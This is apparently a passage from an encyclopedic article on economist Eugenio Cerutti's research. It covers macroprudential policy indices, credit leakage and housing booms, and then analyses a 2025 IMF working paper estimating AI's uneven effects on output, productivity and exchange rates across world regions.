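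Several surveys, including the IMF survey used to build the first index, omitted China's reserve requirements. Survey answers depend on how officials classify a rule, and a government may regard reserve requirements as monetary policy even when it also uses them to protect banks.

The new data showed that governments adjust some rules often and others rarely. Reserve requirements on local-currency deposits had 129 quarters of tightening and 166 of loosening, loan-to-value caps had 72 and 25, and limits on interbank exposures had 24 and 1.

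Where changes in mortgage caps and reserve requirements had a statistically significant link with credit growth, governments mostly tightened them when credit was growing fast. Canada and Hong Kong sometimes tightened mortgage caps while interest rates were falling, presumably to stop low borrowing costs from feeding a housing boom. General capital requirements followed the opposite pattern, because international reforms tended to take effect after crises, when lending was already weak. A researcher who ignored this timing could easily blame the new requirements for a slowdown that the crisis had caused.

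The running total starts at zero for every country in 2000, so a country that kept strict rules unchanged scores the same as one that kept lax rules unchanged. Cerutti and his co-authors warned against using it to rank countries. For most rules, small and large changes also score the same. In a 2019 IMF paper, Alam, Alter and colleagues objected that indices of this type cannot give the quantitative effects that policymakers need. A finance ministry, for example, could not use a +1 to estimate the effect of cutting the maximum mortgage from 90 to 80 percent of a home's value.

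Later researchers have tried to improve on this. *Capital Flows and the Stabilizing Role of Macroprudential Policies in CESEE* (2020), which covers central, eastern and southeastern Europe, uses an index that accounts for when governments announced policy changes and, where possible, how large the changes were. Cerutti and colleagues have also continued to maintain their own database, which has a version dated January 2025.

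### Where the lending goes instead

A rule can slow lending by domestic banks more than it slows total borrowing. A company that can't get a loan at home may borrow from a bank abroad or from a nonbank, such as an investment fund or a finance company. Economists call this leakage.

The first index already gave some evidence of leakage across borders. In open economies, a rise of 1.5 in the index was associated with a 6 percentage point increase in a measure of reliance on cross-border lending, about a third of its usual variation. Causation could run the other way, since a government worried about foreign borrowing has more reason to introduce rules. If leakage is the explanation, the policy has the side effect of replacing domestic loans with foreign credit that can dry up for reasons outside the country. Cerutti, Claessens and Laeven suggested that some governments might need to coordinate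 macroprudential rules with measures that restrict capital flows.

Cerutti returned to the problem with Haonan Zhou, his co-author on covered interest parity, in a 2018 working paper, *Cross-border Banking and the Circumvention of Macroprudential and Capital Control Measures*. Capital controls restrict the movement of money into or out of a country. It makes sense to consider them together with macroprudential measures because restricting one form of lending may shift money to another. For instance, a foreign bank that faces limits on direct loans may be able to lend through a local subsidiary.

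More recently, Cerutti has studied nonbanks. *From Banks to Nonbanks* (2025), with Bruno Albuquerque, Nanyu Chen and Melih Firat, is about how macroprudential and monetary policy affect lending to companies. RePEc also lists a 2026 working paper, *Banking on Nonbanks*, by Albuquerque, Cerutti, Firat and Benedikt Kagerer.

A capital requirement applies to banks, so a borrower can avoid its effects by borrowing from a fund. A loan-to-value cap is harder to avoid, at least within the country, because it can cover a home purchase no matter who provides the money.

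David Martinez-Miera and Eva Schliephake modeled leakage to nonbanks in the same conference volume as Cerutti's chapter. In their model, whether leakage is harmful depends partly on how competitive banks are. When regulators make banks hold more capital, some borrowers lose access to bank loans. Unregulated lenders can serve them, which reduces the harm to borrowers and lets regulators be stricter with banks. But if banks have enough market power to overcharge, some customers leave for lenders that are less efficient at serving them. A stronger unregulated sector can then make the economy worse off and justify looser rules for banks.

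### Housing booms

Macroprudential rules affect ordinary borrowers most directly through housing. Cerutti had written about house prices and household debt for a 2013 IMF report on the Nordic countries. He then wrote *Housing finance and real-estate booms* with Jihad Dagher and Giovanni Dell'Ariccia, his co-author on bank branches and subsidiaries. The paper came out as an IMF staff note in 2015 and a journal article in 2017.

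Cerutti's conference chapter cites this work for the view that loan-to-value caps can help restrain household debt, especially in advanced economies. That gives governments a reason to use them even if, as results from the first index suggested, they have little effect on house prices. Price booms do the most damage when rising debt finances them. Suppose the price of a $200,000 house falls by 20 percent, to $160,000. An owner with a $180,000 mortgage now owes more than the house is worth, and the lender faces a loss if the owner stops paying. An owner with a $120,000 mortgage still has $40,000 of equity.

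*Not all housing cycles are created equal*, published in the *Journal of International Money and Finance* in 2026, is about the wider economic consequences of housing booms. Cerutti wrote it with Albuquerque, Richard Varghese and Yosuke Kido, who also co-wrote the AI paper. In their data, they distinguish housing booms from ordinary expansions. A regulator has to make the same distinction while prices are still rising, because tightening mortgage rules in an ordinary expansion keeps buyers with small deposits out of the market and may prevent little harm.

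## The 2025 paper on AI and his part in the IMF's AI work

Cerutti and Kido also worked together on *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap*, an IMF working paper published on 11 April 2025. They and their colleagues estimated how much AI might raise output over ten years in different parts of the world, and concluded that rich countries would gain much more than poor ones. Earlier estimates of AI's effect on a whole economy had mostly covered one country at a time, usually the United States.

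### Seven authors from two departments

SPR, where Cerutti worked, and the Research Department issued the paper jointly. The other authors include Antonio Garcia Pascual, Longji Li, Giovanni Melina, Marina Tavares and Philippe Wingender. The seven names are listed alphabetically, so economists cite the paper as "Cerutti et al." whether or not he led it.

The 2025 paper's main inputs came from work in which Cerutti had no part. In January 2024 the IMF published a study that measured how many jobs AI could affect in each country and how ready each country was to use it. In *Gen-AI*, his lecture slides on that study, Melina lists eight authors, including himself, Li and Tavares but not Cerutti. An event notice from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, lists Melina and Tavares in the Research Department's Structural and Climate Policy Division. Wingender was the first-named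 author of a 2024 study that used the same global model as the 2025 paper.

Cerutti does not appear to have said publicly how he came to the subject or what he contributed, so the following is guesswork. He may have worked mainly on the passages about exchange rates and current accounts (a country's balance of trade and income with the rest of the world), which are closest to his earlier research. He was also writing about housing booms with Kido at around the same time, and one project could have led to the other.

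Melina has been a more visible presenter of the paper than Cerutti. Melina was the guest on a July 2025 podcast about their research, and the agenda for an IMF workshop on AI that December lists him as the paper's speaker (IMF 2025).

Cerutti lists the paper under "Other Papers", apart from his work on banking, capital flows and digital money. As of May 2026, RePEc listed no further AI papers by him. His co-authors Li, Melina and Tavares helped write a January 2026 IMF study of AI and skills. Another co-author, Kido, co-wrote *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), an IMF note on the December workshop. The note reprints the 2025 paper's main chart, and Cerutti is one of nine people thanked in it for comments.

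### From jobs to productivity

The calculation starts with total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Cerutti and his co-authors assumed a TFP gain for the United States and scaled it for other regions using three measures.

AI exposure is the share of employment in occupations whose tasks overlap strongly with what AI can do. The economists took an existing index of that overlap and counted every occupation above the median as exposed. In the 2024 study, about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies were exposed, compared with 42 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries. The measure does not distinguish between exposed workers who may become more productive and those who may lose their jobs.

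AI preparedness is an IMF index from 0 to 1 that averages a country's scores for digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation. AI access, also from 0 to 1, represents how freely a region can obtain chips, computing power and data. It equals 1, meaning no restrictions, in most of the scenarios.

For any one sector of the economy, the comparison with the United States is:

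region's gain ÷ US gain = (region's preparedness × exposure) ÷ (US preparedness × exposure) × region's access

One example is "non-tradable" services, which people mostly buy where they live, such as schooling, health care and shopping. In this sector, low-income countries have a preparedness of 0.35 and an exposure of 0.47, and the United States has 0.77 and 0.67. With full access, the result is (0.35 × 0.47) ÷ (0.77 × 0.67), or about 0.32. If AI makes these services 1 percent more productive in the United States, it makes them 0.32 percent more productive in low-income countries. If access falls to 0.5, the figure drops to 0.16.

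Preparedness explains more of this gap than exposure does. Low-income countries have 70 percent of the American exposure in these services but only 45 percent of the preparedness. (A footnote in the paper puts their preparedness at 0.38, which would raise the result from 32 to 35 percent.)

The formula doesn't determine the size of the American gain, and economists' estimates of it differ by a factor of about ten. Daron Acemoglu of MIT assumed that over ten years companies would profitably automate 4.6 percent of tasks and save 27 percent of the labour cost of each, which gave a TFP gain of about 0.7 percent. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assumed that AI could affect 60 percent of tasks, that using it would be profitable in half of them, and that it would cut labour costs there by 40 percent, which gave a gain of 6.8 percent. Both gains are smaller than the product of the assumed percentages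 because wages are only a little over half of total costs.

Cerutti and his co-authors chose two values in between, 1.5 and 4.3 percent, derived from IMF simulations for Britain. The higher value is equivalent to a little over 0.4 percentage points a year. By one estimate, the information technology sector added 0.47 points a year to US productivity growth between 1995 and 2006, so even in the high case, the gain from AI is roughly the same as that from the internet boom.

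### Who gains, and by how much

The economists fed these gains into the IMF's Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal Model, which divides the world into regions that trade with one another. In the model, higher productivity makes investment more profitable, so companies invest more, and households spend some of the income they expect to earn later. Demand at first rises faster than supply. Inflation picks up slightly and central banks raise interest rates a little, until the extra capacity pushes inflation down again.

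The table shows the inputs for non-tradable services and the resulting rise in each region's total output after ten years, compared with a world without the AI gains.

| Region | Preparedness | Exposure of non-tradable services | Productivity gain in those services (US = 100) | Output gain, high case | Output gain, low case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 0.67 | 100 | 5.4% | 1.8% |
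| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 0.56 | 79 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 0.68 | 0.60 | 79 | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 0.64 | 0.43 | 53 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging markets: Latin America, Middle East, Africa and others | 0.50 | 0.46 | 45 | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging markets: Asia, Russia and others | 0.50 | 0.41 | 40 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 0.47 | 32 | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| World | | | | nearly 4% | 1.3% |

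The paper is inconsistent about its top figure, the one for the United States. The introduction gives 5.6 and 1.9 percent, while the results section gives 5.4 and 1.8. Cerutti and colleagues used 5.4 again in their VoxEU column of May 2025. According to the abstract, the effect in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries, but in the table only the United States reaches double. The claim fits better when the comparison is with the group of remaining countries, which are mostly poor and whose output rises by 2.2 percent in the high case.

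Services in poor countries get a productivity gain about a third the size of America's, but these countries' output rises half as much as America's. Trade is probably the reason, because customers in richer regions can afford to buy more from poor countries.

Two further scenarios change the inputs. In the limited-access scenario, export controls and shortages hold AI access at 0.5 in low-income countries and in all emerging markets except China. Output gains there fall by about one percentage point on average, and the US gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. The 0.5 value is illustrative, not an estimate of the effect of export controls. The economists pointed out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had built an advanced model with less computing power than its rivals used, and that open-source models could help poorer countries catch up.

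In the better-preparedness scenario, each poorer region rises to the level of its best-prepared member, which is Malaysia for emerging Asia and Chile for the group that includes Latin America. Preparedness in low-income countries rises to 0.48, which in the formula above lifts the productivity gain in their services from 32 to 44 percent of the American gain.

The scenario could hardly have closed the gap, because its target is far below the US score of 0.77 and it keeps the mix of jobs the same. It is therefore weak evidence for Cerutti and his co-authors' conclusion that better policy is unlikely to offset the disparities fully, though that conclusion may well be true.

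### Why the dollar might fall

Economists often expect a country that becomes more productive to become more expensive. Suppose car factories raise output per worker and pay higher wages. Schools and hairdressers have to match those wages to keep their staff, so they charge more even though they are no more productive. Prices in that country rise relative to prices abroad, which economists call a real appreciation. This is the Balassa-Samuelson effect, and it depends on productivity rising mostly in making goods that countries trade.

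AI might do the opposite, because it can also raise productivity in health care, education and other services that rarely cross borders. If these become cheaper to provide, a country's prices fall relative to those abroad. Cerutti and his co-authors called this an inverse Balassa-Samuelson effect. In their high case, rich countries' currencies weaken modestly, with the dollar falling most against those of emerging markets and low-income countries. The weaker currencies raise exports by more than the AI investment boom raises imports, so rich countries' current accounts improve.

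The paper's inputs make this explanation less convincing for the United States. American exposure is 0.67 in non-tradable services and averages about 0.64, weighted by size, in the tradable sectors, so productivity rises at almost the same rate in both. Much of the dollar's fall in the model may instead come from American companies producing more of everything and having to cut prices to sell the extra output abroad. Movements in the dollar since 2025 can't settle the matter, because the prediction covers ten years and many other things move exchange rates.

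### How the assumptions have held up

Cerutti and his co-authors called their results suggestive scenarios and listed many of the model's limits. Later research and IMF statements show which of those limits matter most.

A fundamental limitation of the paper's model is that every region starts with a productivity gain, so it is poorly suited to showing AI making a country poorer. In an earlier study that the paper cites, Cristian Alonso and other economists found that output in developing countries could fall when robots replaced unskilled workers. According to Barhoumi and colleagues, participants in the December 2025 workshop had a similar worry, that cheap robots might bring factories back to rich countries and draw investment away from poor ones. Central Banking's *Global AI imbalances expected to hit emerging markets hardest* reports that a panel at the IMF's April 2026 meetings raised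 the same concern about jobs, wages and tax revenues.

The model also has no explicit unemployment, and workers move freely between sectors. So far the overall figures are consistent with those assumptions. In October 2026 the IMF's managing director, Georgieva (2026), wrote in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI had had no apparent impact on the job market. But she also cited IMF research on Asia and the Pacific showing that employers' demand for workers had fallen by about 10 percent in highly exposed occupations, while demand for people who can use AI had grown. If many people lost their jobs at once, they would spend less, and the early rise in demand and inflation that the model predicts might not happen.

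The IMF estimate looks too generous to poor countries. In an OECD paper, *AI and the Global Productivity Divide*, Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues (2025) compared it with early data on who uses ChatGPT. Use per person in low-income countries was about a tenth of that in high-income ones, a much wider gap than the one in preparedness. They suggested that some obstacles block AI completely. A village without electricity gets nothing from AI, but the IMF formula would still assign it part of the benefit. However, ChatGPT is only one product, and use could spread a great deal in ten years. The OECD economists noted that poor countries have young workforces, which may help, but they expected the obstacles to outweigh the advantages.

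Costs inside companies also slow the gains from AI. At a panel during the April 2026 meetings, Neil Thompson of MIT compared AI to broadband, which is cheap to bring near a house but expensive to bring inside, according to MIT FutureTech's *Real reasons AI gains are slow* (2026). Barhoumi and colleagues noted that the 2025 paper does not explicitly account for such organisational frictions. These could delay the gains in rich countries too.

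Work by Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, most of them at the BIS, supports the overall ranking of countries. Using actual growth figures from 56 economies and 16 industries, they found that industries with high AI exposure grew faster in 2022–23 in countries that were better prepared for AI. They estimated that a standard rise in preparedness would add 0.6 percentage points to growth in advanced economies and 0.45 in emerging ones, relative to the country with the smallest effect.

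This is only partly an independent check, because the BIS study uses the same IMF preparedness index and takes its exposure measure from the same source. ChatGPT was released only in November 2022, so it had little time to affect output in those years. Finance and information services may have grown faster in well-prepared countries for other reasons, such as better digital infrastructure.

Measuring exposure by jobs may understate China's gain. Manufacturing workers score low because AI can't do much of their work directly, but it could make the machines beside them more productive. Cerutti and his co-authors acknowledged this limitation, which matters more if AI and robotics advance together, as both of the workshop's scenarios assumed.

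The headline numbers depend most on the size of the US productivity gain, which the economists assumed in advance. As late as April 2026, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said that macroeconomic data did not yet reflect AI adoption, according to Lokmat Times' *AI boom yet to lift global productivity* (2026). Expectations have still risen. In October Georgieva wrote that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade. That compounds to roughly 5 percent, compared with nearly 4 percent in the paper's high case. The workshop's scenarios went much further, assuming that AI would be able to do most cognitive and physical tasks by the early 2030s. If anything like that happens, the paper's high case, which is the size of the internet boom, will have been far too low.

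The paper also leaves out the financial side of AI, which is closer to Cerutti's usual field. Georgieva said the boom has begun as a surge in demand, as the model predicted, but that debt is paying for a growing part of it. The largest data-centre companies' share of investment-grade bond sales rose from under 1 percent to 10 percent in two years. She warned that a fall in AI share prices could spread losses around the world, because investors hold so many of these assets across borders. The 2025 model doesn't include foreign ownership of companies, so it can't estimate those losses.

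By 2026 the IMF was also worried about dependence on foreign AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence* page lists an April panel with the same title as the 2025 paper. *AI and the Resilience Gap* (2026), the IMF's notice for a panel on the same day, describes economies that rely on a few advanced models and on computing power concentrated elsewhere. The 2025 paper treats limited access as a lasting shortage, but a country that builds its banks and hospitals around foreign AI faces a different risk if the supplier suddenly cuts it off. That risk resembles the sudden withdrawal of foreign lenders, which Cerutti had studied in his research on capital flows.
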